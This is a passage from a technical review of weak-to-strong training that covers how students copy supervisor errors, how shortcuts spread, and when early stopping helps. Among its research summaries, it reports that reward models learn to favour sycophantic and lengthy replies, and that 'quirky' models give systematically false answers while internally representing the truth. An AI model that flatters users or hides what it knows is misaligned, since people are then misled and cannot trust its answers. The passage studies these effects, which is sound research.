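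These results don't transfer directly to weak-to-strong training, because the students were no larger than their teachers and also trained on correct labels. Part of the asymmetry is also expected. Independently trained models already agree on most of the inputs that the teacher gets right, so agreement has more room to rise on the teacher's mistakes.

### Adjusting for chance

When researchers compare many pairs of models, they need to allow for differences in accuracy. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency that corrects for this:

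κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement assumes their errors are independent. In the worked example, the expected agreement is 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60. The observed agreement is 0.80, so κ is 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would if their errors were independent, and 1 means they err on exactly the same questions.

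Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, relate κ to copying by imagining a model that copies another's response with some probability and otherwise responds independently. If both models are equally accurate, κ equals the copying probability; otherwise, a correction factor applies. Under this interpretation, the copying probability in the example is about 48%.

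We shouldn't take that number literally. The ground-truth student never saw the supervisor's answers, but it is 85% accurate and shares 90 mistakes with the supervisor, which gives a κ of 0.25 and a copying probability of about 21%. The calculation assumes that responses are independent unless one model copies the other, but models tend to miss the same difficult questions, so we still need the control after adjusting for chance.

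Klein and colleagues also warn that κ is noisy and depends on how close the models' accuracies are. It can't be high when one model is much more accurate than the other, and it is always 0 when exactly one of them is perfect. In their simulations, 95% confidence intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 test items.

Goel and colleagues adapted error consistency for language models. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses each model's probabilities instead of only its top answer. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, which is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each sampled its answers from its probabilities.

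The expected agreement is

m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and k is the number of options. The last factor assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The two agreement values then go into the formula for κ. With two options and hard answers, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

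Using probabilities makes the measure more sensitive to near-ties. A model that gives two options 49% and 51% behaves almost the same as one that gives them 51% and 49%, although their top answers differ. But using probabilities also makes the score depend on confidence. Suppose two identical models give 80% to the correct answer on every two-way question. Observed and expected agreement are both 0.68, so CAPA is 0. A method that makes a student more confident can therefore change its CAPA score without changing any of its answers.

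### Similarity before training and the gain from it

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to predict which students would benefit from weak labels. They measured each student's similarity to its supervisor before weak-to-strong training, when they had trained only a classification layer on top of the student. They defined the gain as the student's accuracy after training on weak labels minus its accuracy before, so a student could gain without overtaking its supervisor.

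Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Similarity alone explains 72% of the variance in gain, but only 12% of the variance that remains after accounting for that difference.

A student may learn more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own. The control results support this. When the supervisor was right and the ground-truth student was wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% when both were wrong. Weakly trained students therefore learned some correct answers from their supervisors that students trained on correct labels had missed, so the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit, and agreeing with the supervisor can help as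 well as harm.

Although the correlation is based on 180 training runs, it is fairly weak evidence because the comparison is largely between 15 tasks. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs on the same task. The team also dropped three weaker supervisors after some of their students lost accuracy, and copying may have done the most damage in those cases. They acknowledge that the correlation does not establish causation.

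### More capable models make more similar mistakes

In a separate analysis, Goel and colleagues compared the errors of 130 language models on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were, on average, to those of other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend held in all 14 subjects of one collection and most tasks in the other. It was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions did not explain it.

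Kim and colleagues found the same trend in their leaderboard data. Neither result shows that strong students copy more from weak supervisors. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy and left out pairs from the same developer, partly to avoid cases in which one model had learned from another. But if capable models increasingly make the same mistakes on their own, raw agreement will overstate copying by more, which makes a control more important.

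Two models can also have highly correlated errors without sharing many of them. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgments from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because it also depends on each model's error rate.

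### What the scores can hide

When a question has only two possible answers, a student and supervisor that both get it wrong must have given the same answer. One may have misread the question while the other lacked a fact, and the score can't distinguish this from copying. Questions with more options give better evidence. Suppose both models are wrong on 175 four-option questions but choose the same wrong option on only 120. The student can't have copied the supervisor's answer on the other 55. The 120 matches still need to be compared with a control, since models often choose the same wrong option without training on each other's labels.

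PGR does not show which mistakes remain. With a ceiling of 85%, the student in the example has a PGR of one third. It would have the same PGR if all 250 of its mistakes were also the supervisor's (95% agreement with the supervisor) or if none of them were (45% agreement). A developer might prefer a student whose mistakes differ from the supervisor's, because disagreements between the two would then reveal many of those mistakes.

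Faulty answer keys are another problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that benchmarks often carry over errors from older datasets. Of the items its automatic method flagged as suspicious, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Earlier work by Northcutt and colleagues, cited in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), found that such errors can lead developers to choose the worse of two models.

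Errors in the test's answer key can make copying look more or less common than it is. If the supervisor and student both give the correct answer but the key is wrong, their agreement counts as a shared mistake. The ground-truth student will often give the same answer, and subtracting the mistakes it shares with the supervisor then removes the error. But the supervisor also trained on ground truth, and may have learned a pattern of faulty labels that the test key repeats. A student that corrects the supervisor on such a question then appears to have made a new mistake. Training the ground-truth student on the same faulty labels doesn't fix this, because it may learn the pattern too.

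Even if the answer key were perfect, the estimate of 85 copied mistakes would be uncertain. If weak labels introduced 95 shared mistakes and removed 10, the choice of test questions alone would give a 95% margin of error of about 20 mistakes. Differences between training runs add to this, so a reliable estimate requires training both students several times. The counts also use only each model's most probable answer, so they miss errors that appear only when outputs are sampled, which are covered in the discussion of soft and hard labels.

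### Counting shared mistakes without an answer key

All of these measures need correct answers, which a developer may not have for the tasks that matter most. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial solution that uses pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 < 72" and "61 > 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share a mistake, which a developer can count without knowing which claim is false.

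This count is a minimum. Suppose two models share mistakes on 10 of 100 pairs of claims. On 6 of those 10, both models accept both claims, and the method detects the mistake. On the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so the method can't distinguish them from correct answers. In tests of 15 models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method could certify at least 11% as shared mistakes.

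A student that has learned a simple rule from its supervisor may apply it consistently and produce few contradictions. The method also counts every shared mistake, whatever its cause, so measuring copying would still require a control student trained on correct labels.

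## Adopting the supervisor's shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that often accompanies the right answer but does not determine it, such as the background of a photograph. A supervisor that relies on a shortcut gets most ordinary cases right and makes its mistakes where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Those mistakes follow a pattern in the input, so a student can learn to make them too.

### How a background becomes a rule

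Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying shortcuts, asks whether a picture shows a waterbird or a landbird. Its creators pasted birds onto separate landscape photographs, and in most cases they matched the background to the bird. The training set contains:

| | Water background | Land background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

A model that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures correctly, or 95%. It would misclassify the 240 minority pictures, in which the bird and background don't match. On a test set with equal numbers in all four groups, it would score 50%.

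Suppose a supervisor has learned exactly this background rule and labels new pictures for a student. It labels a duck in a forest "landbird" and an owl beside a lake "waterbird". The background now predicts every weak label, so a student can fit all of them by using it. The bird predicts only some of the labels, and how many depends on the student's pictures:

- If 5% of them are minority pictures, the bird predicts 95% of the labels. A student with good features for birds from pretraining could fit nearly all the labels by recognizing birds, and would then correct its supervisor.
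- If 50% of them are minority pictures, the bird predicts half the labels, which is no better than guessing. Only the background can lower the student's loss.

Developers often balance the groups in the training data to stop a model from learning a shortcut. This works when the labels are correct, but when the supervisor itself relies on the shortcut, balancing gives the student clearer evidence for the shortcut.

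A low error rate doesn't prevent the student from adopting the shortcut, because in Li and Cai's projection account the student inherits even small errors that its features can express. Strong image models can represent backgrounds, and networks often learn such simple cues early in training.

A test set with the same imbalance as the training data would also hide the problem, because a student that had learned only the background rule would score 95% on it. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that in distillation, students generally agreed with their teachers on data like the training set but often diverged widely on other data. A student could also amplify a bias that its teacher had only partly lost.

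### When the student's data differ from the supervisor's

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied what happens when the minority group makes up different shares of the supervisor's and student's training data. Let a be the minority's share of the supervisor's data, b its share of the student's data and t its share of the test data. A test with t = 0.5 gives both groups equal weight.

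The theory covers tasks with numerical answers. Each input has core features (the bird), which determine the answer, and background features, which indicate the input's group. Both models are linear, use fixed pretrained features, and could represent the true answer exactly. But the supervisor's features mix bird and background more than the student's do. When the supervisor learns from a limited number of noisy labels, it misestimates how the answer depends on the bird, and the size of this error varies with the background.

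The formulas are simplest when the two models' background features have nothing in common. With plenty of weak labels, the average squared errors approach

supervisor's error = c [1 + k + D(t − a)²]

student's error = c [1 + D(b − a)²]

The factor c is the variance of the noise in the supervisor's training labels, multiplied by the number of core features and divided by the number of those labels. The supervisor uses k background features. D is the squared distance between the two groups in those features, relative to the spread within a group.

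Subtracting the student's error from the supervisor's gives the improvement:

gain = c [k + D(t − a)² − D(b − a)²]

The student always avoids the error k, which comes from the supervisor's extra features. The supervisor also has error from the mismatch between its training data and the test data. The student instead has error from the mismatch between the supervisor's data and its own, so its gain over the supervisor shrinks as the squared difference between a and b grows.

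A line fitted to noisy points is most reliable near the average of the data. Similarly, the supervisor classifies birds most reliably against the average background in its training set. The student can't represent how the supervisor's answers vary with the background, so it learns the average of those answers over its own pictures. If both models' data have the same mix of backgrounds, that average falls where the supervisor is most reliable.

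The table shows the errors in units of c for a balanced test, one background feature (k = 1) and D = 20:

| Minority share, supervisor's data | Minority share, student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.00 | 5.05 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 40% | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.20 | 2.80 | −0.60 |

When the shares match, the student beats its supervisor. The last row uses shares from an example by Liu and colleagues, in which the student does worse than its supervisor if D is larger than 12.5k. With one background feature, this happens when the two groups are more than about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Adding more weak labels cannot fix this.

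If the models' background features overlap, the student's error becomes

c [1 + s + ‖(b − a)v + (t − b)w‖²]

where s measures the overlap, v is the difference between the groups in the supervisor's features (so that ‖v‖² = D), and w is the part of v that the student's features also capture. If the two models represent backgrounds identically, then s = k and w = v, and the student's error equals the supervisor's whatever data the student gets. This agrees with the projection account. With partial overlap, the best minority share for the student's data can differ from the supervisor's.

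Balancing the student's data can also even out its error between the two groups, but its overall error may be higher than if its data had the same group shares as the supervisor's. With unrelated background features and a limited number of weak labels, the gap in error between the groups is proportional to 1 − 2b, where b is one group's share of the student's data. The gap disappears at b = 0.5, even if the supervisor's data were unbalanced.

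In this theory's model, the background is unrelated to the correct answer. The supervisor's errors come only from noise and limited data, so it would make no mistakes with unlimited training labels. But a real supervisor in the waterbirds example may have learned to treat a water background as a sign of a waterbird. Only experiments can show whether the theory's predictions hold for shortcuts of that kind.

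### Tests on four image datasets

Liu and colleagues paired five pretrained image models as supervisors and students. They trained only a classification layer on each model and tested on balanced data. They changed the minority share in the student's data while keeping the supervisor's data and the number of pictures the student received the same.

They did this once with supervisors trained on balanced data and once with supervisors trained on each dataset's original, unbalanced mix. BFFHQ is a set of face images in which most young people are women and most old people are men. In BG-COCO, which the team built, cats usually appear indoors and dogs outdoors. ImageNet-9 has nine kinds of object, each with backgrounds typical of its kind.

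| Dataset | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: pairs whose gain rose with more minority pictures | Unbalanced supervisor: pairs whose gain fell when the student's data became balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The last column shows that when the supervisor had trained on unbalanced data, balancing only the student's data reduced the gain in 32 of 40 cases. The supervisor stayed the same, so the student must have become less accurate in those cases, even though the test was balanced too. The gain in accuracy on the group where the student did worst also shrank in 22 of the 30 cases where Liu and colleagues could measure it.

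The extra minority pictures probably hurt because the supervisor labels them badly. A supervisor that is right on 98% of majority pictures and 60% of minority ones would make 39 mistakes in a set of 1,000 pictures with a 5% minority. If the set were split evenly between the two groups, it would make 210 mistakes, 200 of which follow the background. Most labels in each group are still correct, so the student could learn to label both groups correctly with unlimited data, but it may not with limited data.

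As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a weak label less than cross-entropy does. This raised average accuracy over ordinary weak-to-strong training by a relative 7.02% on Waterbirds, 4.32% on BFFHQ, 7.50% on BG-COCO and 11.73% on ImageNet-9.

The 40 cases are not independent because the pairs share models. The experiments trained only the last layer, and full fine-tuning could change how much a student relies on the background. Still, the same pattern appeared with four different shortcuts.

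### Word cues and unfairness in language models

Shortcuts also occur in text. The supervisor that accepts any answer repeating words from the question, for example, relies on word overlap. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured the effect of two other shortcuts on BERT. One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, and contradictions in its training data often contain words such as "no" and "never". BERT's accuracy was 82.8% on average but 65.9% on the worst combination of answer and cue. The other task was to detect toxic comments, where a mention of a religion, race or gender can serve as a cue. BERT's accuracy on this task was 92.1% on average and 55.6% on the worst combination.

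BERT learned these shortcuts from ordinary training labels, and a small supervisor model fine-tuned the same way would probably reproduce them in its weak labels. OpenAI's student models quickly learned errors tied to prompt length, but the researchers had created those errors on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often students learn naturally occurring shortcuts from their supervisors.

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, came closer to testing this. They used a language model with 14 million weights to supervise one with 410 million. The models predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between the share of men and the share of women whom the model predicted to be high earners.

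With ordinary training, the student was as unfair as its supervisor. The team then added a penalty to the supervisor's loss that discouraged predictions from varying with sex. This made both models fairer, even though the student's training included no such penalty. The student became fairer than its supervisor only when both models trained with the penalty. Across the training methods, unfairness fell by up to 3 percentage points, or 60%, while accuracy fell by no more than 1.5%.

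The unchanged gap under ordinary training is weak evidence of copying. More men than women had high incomes in the 1994 census, so a student trained on the true incomes would probably have shown a gap as well. The result with the penalized supervisor is more convincing, because only the weak labels changed and the student's bias changed with them.

The students did not copy their supervisors' other weaknesses in the same way. In separate tests, even without any penalty, they were more robust than their supervisors to changes in writing style and to deliberately misleading edits. A student can therefore keep its supervisor's bias while improving on the supervisor in several other ways.

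### Length and flattery in reward models

Reward models learn from people's choices between replies, and those choices depend on more than quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer replies are over-represented among those people choose, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which reply is chosen. A reward model can then score replies partly by length or agreement with the user, which would reproduce the raters' errors when the better reply is shorter or less agreeable.

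Models seem to adopt their supervisors' shortcuts often. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that in the overwhelming majority of comparisons where reward models were confidently wrong, they had relied on length. Balancing the data did not reliably remove this bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models used to judge replies preferred a structured version, such as one with lists, 89.5% of the time and a wordier version 60.1% of the time. It concludes that standard training magnifies subtle patterns in the preference data. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), any reward model trained on common public datasets is also likely to be biased toward the writing style of particular model families.

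Removing a shortcut can also remove useful information. Length, for example, is sometimes a valid sign of quality, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length. Both methods also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer reply.

The labels can also come from a model. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma compared replies using the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Gemma's choices still favored sycophancy, and a reward model fitted to them gave sycophantic replies extra credit. But this reward model was a simple formula with one weight for each quality, so the experiment doesn't show what a more capable student would have done.

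Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the weak-to-strong setup in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. Models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights supervised models with 8 billion, and the researchers tested the resulting reward models on preference datasets that neither model had trained on. One student was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor on the dataset they had trained on, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another dataset about harmful replies. Another student, trained with the loss term that encourages confidence, had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own dataset but was less accurate than its supervisor on a different one. A PGR that large is possible only when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor, so it is a poor measure of the size of the improvement.

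Le and colleagues suggest that training on weak labels pulls the student toward features specific to one dataset. They had some success with a penalty that keeps the student's internal features close to their pretrained values. Their result fits with the students having learned shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the shortcuts came from the supervisor, because correct labels from a single dataset could also teach shortcuts.

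### Answering by the shortcut while representing the truth

A model that answers by a shortcut may still have the information it needs to answer correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain gray. These models trained on correct labels, with different shares of matching backgrounds:

| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, normal test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, gray backgrounds |
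| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The model in the last row was trained without any mismatched pictures, and it classified most of the hardest test pictures by their background. When the background wasn't misleading, it recognized birds about as well as the other models.

The Waterbirds model's features described both bird and background, but its final layer gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore discarded that layer and trained a new one on a small balanced set with correct labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background usually matches the bird and so helps to classify it. The gains were smaller for text, where worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7% in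 the contradiction task and from 55.6% to 70.1% in the toxicity task.

The correct answer is not always so easy to recover from a network's features. In one artificial dataset, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The digit was much easier to learn, and when it always matched the vehicle in training, the network's features held far less usable information about the vehicle. But when it matched in 99% of pictures, a new classifier could identify the vehicle from the features almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone.

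Burns and colleagues found something similar after training on weak labels. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal features and leaves the model itself unchanged. On a selection of their language tasks, average accuracies were:

| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Probe trained on ground truth, using the base model's features | 72% |
| Model fine-tuned on weak labels, then probe trained on ground truth | 78% |
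| Whole model fine-tuned on ground truth | 82% |

After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, the probe closed 60% of the gap between its accuracy on the base model and the accuracy of full fine-tuning on ground truth. It was also noticeably more accurate than students trained only on weak labels. Training on the weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's features, even though some of the labels were wrong.

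Burns and colleagues connect this to Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that biased training produced biased answers but good features. However, the bias in the Waterbirds models came from unbalanced pictures with correct labels, while the bias in OpenAI's students came from wrong labels. The probe result is also an average over all questions, so it doesn't show how many of the mistakes that the probe corrected were copied from the supervisor, or whether any came from a shortcut.

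Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the models' middle layers could usually still separate true from false when the output was wrong. The best probing method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. However, these models had to answer correctly whenever "Bob" was absent, so their training encouraged them to keep computing the truth. Training a student only on its supervisor's labels may encourage this less.

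A developer normally needs some correct labels to use information that a student still holds. Retraining the last layer also requires examples in which the shortcut fails, so the developer has to know what the shortcut is. A shortcut such as a lake behind an owl is easy to identify, but a weak supervisor's mistakes come from its lack of ability, and nobody may know which features it relied on. Burns and colleagues describe learning from weak labels as a particularly difficult case of removing bias, because the bias is unknown.

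## Stopping training before the errors are learned

In early stopping, a developer tries to end training before the student learns the supervisor's errors. The developer doesn't need to know which features misled the supervisor, and stopping early takes less computing than full training. But it helps only if the student learns the right answers faster than the errors, and the developer has to find the right moment to stop, usually without correct labels.

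### Fast and slow components

The arithmetic is simplest for a student with fixed features that trains on squared error in infinitely small steps, a process that mathematicians call gradient flow. The supervisor's predictions then split into independent components, each tied to one pattern in the inputs. Let w be the size of a component in the supervisor's predictions and c its size in the student's. Training closes the gap at a rate proportional to the gap itself:

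dc/dt = s(w − c)

Here t is training time and s is the strength of the component. If the student starts with c = 0, the solution is

c(t) = w (1 − e^(−st))

After time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of a component with strength s. The strength depends on the student's features and on the training inputs. In linear regression with uncorrelated features, it is the variance of the feature, so the student learns faster from features that vary more between inputs.

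Suppose the supervisor's predictions consist of a correct signal of strength 1 and one error. The table shows how much of each the student has learned, for a slow error and for a fast one:

| Training time | Signal (strength 1) | Slow error (strength 0.1) | Fast error (strength 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 10% | 86% |
| 3 | 95% | 26% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 100% | 95% | 100% |

With the slow error, time 3 is a good moment to stop. By time 30, the student is almost a copy of its supervisor. With the fast error, no stopping time separates the signal from the error, because the student has always learned a larger share of the error.

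To convert these shares into accuracy, suppose the signal has a size of 1 and the error a size of 0.5. The supervisor's average squared error is then 0.25. With the slow error, the student's average squared error falls to about 0.02 near time 2.7 and then climbs back toward 0.25. With the fast error, it falls throughout training but never drops below 0.25, so the student should train for as long as possible and can at best match its supervisor.

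Stopping also fails when the truth and the error share a component. Suppose a garden adds $20,000 to a house's price, but the supervisor adds $30,000. If this component has strength 1, the student's estimate reaches $20,000 at about time 1.1, then continues toward $30,000. Stopping at time 1.1 would get the value of a garden right, but it would leave every other component of the same strength at two thirds of its proper size.

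According to the formula, the student learns strong components first, whether or not they are correct. Early stopping therefore works only when the truth lies mostly in strong components and the errors lie mostly in weak ones. Because random errors share no pattern and spread thinly over many weak components, they usually meet this condition, but systematic errors may not. OpenAI's students learned errors tied to prompt length faster than an ordinary supervisor's errors, which suggests that prompt length is closer to a strong component.

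### Accuracy during a single pass

Language models can show the same rise and fall. Burns and colleagues (2023) tracked the accuracy of reward-modeling students during training. Accuracy typically rose until the end when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, but when the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the student finished one pass through the data.

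The team estimated how much accuracy the students lost by comparing each student at its most accurate stopping point with itself at other stopping points. They found the most accurate point by checking the student's answers to the test questions against the correct ones.

| Task | Compared with | Extra PGR from stopping at the most accurate point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward modeling | End of training | About 5 points |
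| Language tasks | End of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks | Stopping when accuracy on held-out weak labels peaked | 10 points |

If a supervisor is 70% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, 15 PGR points are worth 3 points of accuracy.

This stopping rule uses the hidden labels, so a developer who had only weak labels could not apply it. Burns and colleagues say it "cheats" and do not count it as a valid method. The figures may also be slightly too high, because the team used the same noisy test scores to choose the stopping point and to report the accuracy there. They are best read as an estimate of how much a better stopping rule could improve accuracy.

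In reward modeling, the gain from stopping early added to the gain from first training the student on the text of the conversations without any ratings. With both methods, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was competitive with the PGR on language tasks and chess.

The team also tried to reduce overfitting with an auxiliary confidence loss. It trains the student toward the target (1 − α) × the weak label + α × the student's current answer, with that answer rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.5 (0.75 for the largest students) over the first fifth of training, so a wrong label has less effect on a student that already disagrees with it.

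For large gaps between supervisor and student on the language tasks, using ground truth instead of weak labels to decide when to stop added 15 PGR points under ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss therefore seems to prevent much of the late decline that a perfect stopping rule would avoid, without needing ground-truth labels.

### Why accuracy can fall after the student has learned the task

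The gradient-flow formula assumes squared error. With cross-entropy, a student can learn the right answers and then partly unlearn them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* explains that once the student answers confidently, correct labels produce little loss, while wrong labels still produce large losses.

For a two-way choice, each example pushes the student's output toward its label with a force equal to 1 minus the probability that the student gives that label. Suppose 85 of 100 labels are correct and the student puts 95% on the true answer on every example. The 85 correct labels then push with a force of 0.05 each, for a total of 4.25. The 15 wrong labels push with a force of 0.95 each, for a total of 14.25.

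If the wrong labels are random, training on them mainly lowers the student's confidence, without necessarily changing its answers, until the effects of the correct and wrong labels balance at 85% confidence. If the wrongly labeled examples share a feature that few correctly labeled ones have, training on them can reverse the student's answers wherever that feature appears.

In the paper's model, some inputs contain an easy clue to the answer, some a hard clue, and some both. The supervisor can use only the easy clue, so it correctly labels inputs with both clues and guesses on those with only the hard one. A stronger student can learn the hard clue from the correctly labeled inputs that contain both, and then use it to correct the supervisor's guesses.

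Whether this student needs early stopping depends on how many labels it has. In the simulation described earlier, it beat its supervisor with 2,000 labels but not with 75, and neither result depended on stopping early. With 20,000 labels, the student reached near-perfect test accuracy early in training, when the share of weak labels it matched was still about equal to the share that were correct. Further training raised its agreement with the weak labels and lowered its test accuracy.

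The paper proves that, with plentiful data, the student at some point early in training gives the true answer for every training example, including the mislabeled ones. The later decline appeared in the simulations, but the paper does not prove it.

A test with handwritten digits gave similar results. The researchers joined pairs of digits that were both odd or both even, dimmed the digits from 4 to 9 to make them hard clues, and surrounded each digit with noise. The models had to classify each pair as odd or even. Every student trained for 300 passes.

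| Weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 86.06% | 84.62% | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% | 88.34% | 2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% | 88.46% | 2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% | 87.44% | 0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% | 86.55% | 0.69 |

The gain rises and then shrinks, as the theory predicts for students that train without stopping. The evidence is weak, though, because each figure is an average of five runs, and the students' accuracies had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4 points between runs.

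### Errors that early stopping can remove

Two other sets of proofs show which errors a student can avoid by stopping, and both make strong assumptions about where the errors lie.

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) studies a network with one hidden layer and inputs that form tight clusters. All inputs in a cluster have the same true label, but some of their training labels are wrong. The paper proves that after a small number of training steps, the network gives the true label for every training example and for new inputs near the clusters. If the labels are −1 and +1, this holds with up to a quarter of the labels in every cluster wrong.

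The proof separates the changes that training can make to the network's outputs into a few strong directions and many weak ones. Training can move a whole cluster toward its majority label along the strong directions. To give one input a different label from its close neighbors, it has to use the weak directions, which requires moving the network's weights much farther from their starting values.

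Li and colleagues checked for this structure in a network with about 270,000 weights, using 10,000 photographs of airplanes and automobiles. Only 10 to 20 directions were more than a tenth as strong as the strongest one. In another test, they replaced half of the training labels for images of handwritten digits with random ones. When they stopped training early, the network still gave the true label for nearly 100% of its training images.

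The theorem depends on the limit on errors within each cluster. If a supervisor mislabels every input in one cluster, the wrong label is the majority label there. The network then learns it as early as it learns the correct labels elsewhere, and through the same strong directions. The chemistry supervisor from the earlier example makes this kind of error, because it mislabels every chemistry item.

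*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes errors from an actual weak supervisor. The supervisor and student are both networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer, but the supervisor has few hidden units and the student has many. The supervisor learns from unlimited correct data, so it errs only because it has too few units to represent the target.

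A supervisor built from random units tends to make errors that early stopping can remove. Each unit responds to a mixture of simple and complex patterns. When the supervisor combines a few units to approximate a simple target, it cannot cancel all the complex patterns, so some remain as errors in its predictions. The student represents simple patterns more strongly than complex ones, so it learns the simple ones first. If training stops before the student learns the complex ones, it has learned the target but little of the supervisor's error.

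In one case with linear networks, the student's error is the square of the supervisor's, up to constant and logarithmic factors. In simulations with a student of 16,384 units and supervisors of 16 to 256 units, the student also had much lower error than its supervisor when training stopped at the right time. With further training this advantage shrank, and at convergence the two had the same error.

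Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on the improvement. Let E be the supervisor's average squared error, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. For any stopping time,

student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3E) − √(1 − E))² / 4

If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's could therefore be as low as 0.009. The student's error is at least 0.19 when the supervisor's is 0.5, and at least 0.65 when the supervisor's is 0.9. A student in this model cannot become accurate by learning from a supervisor that barely learned the task. Training a chain of students, each on the labels of the one before, has a lower proven bound, but improvement is still limited.

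The positive results assume that the target lies entirely in the student's strongest components. Under this assumption, anything the student learns late is error by definition. If the supervisor also errs in the strongest components, stopping early does not remove those errors.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) extends the analysis to general targets and stopping times. If training stops too early, the student misses any part of the target that lies in components it has not yet learned. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a linear student that trains for fewer steps can filter out noise in its teacher's weakest components.

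*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a different reason to stop early. Its student learns one task from weak labels while keeping pretrained features for other tasks, which a specialized supervisor lacks. Keeping these features is a benefit even if stopping early doesn't change which of the supervisor's mistakes the student copies.

### When fitting every random label is best

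Even with random errors, stopping early isn't always best. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained image networks to tell cats from dogs. The training set held 2,800 correctly labeled photographs of each animal and 1,400 photographs of automobiles, each with a fixed random label. The test set contained only new photographs of cats and dogs.

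In smaller or shallower networks, test accuracy eventually fell as the network fitted the automobile labels. Larger, deeper networks reached their best test accuracy after they had fitted all of those labels, and further training lowered it only slightly. The result was similar when randomly labeled cats and dogs replaced the automobiles.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solved a simpler model exactly to show how this can happen. Each training label follows a linear rule with probability 1 − ε and is a coin flip otherwise. The student is a kernel method, which predicts by measuring how similar a new input is to each training input.

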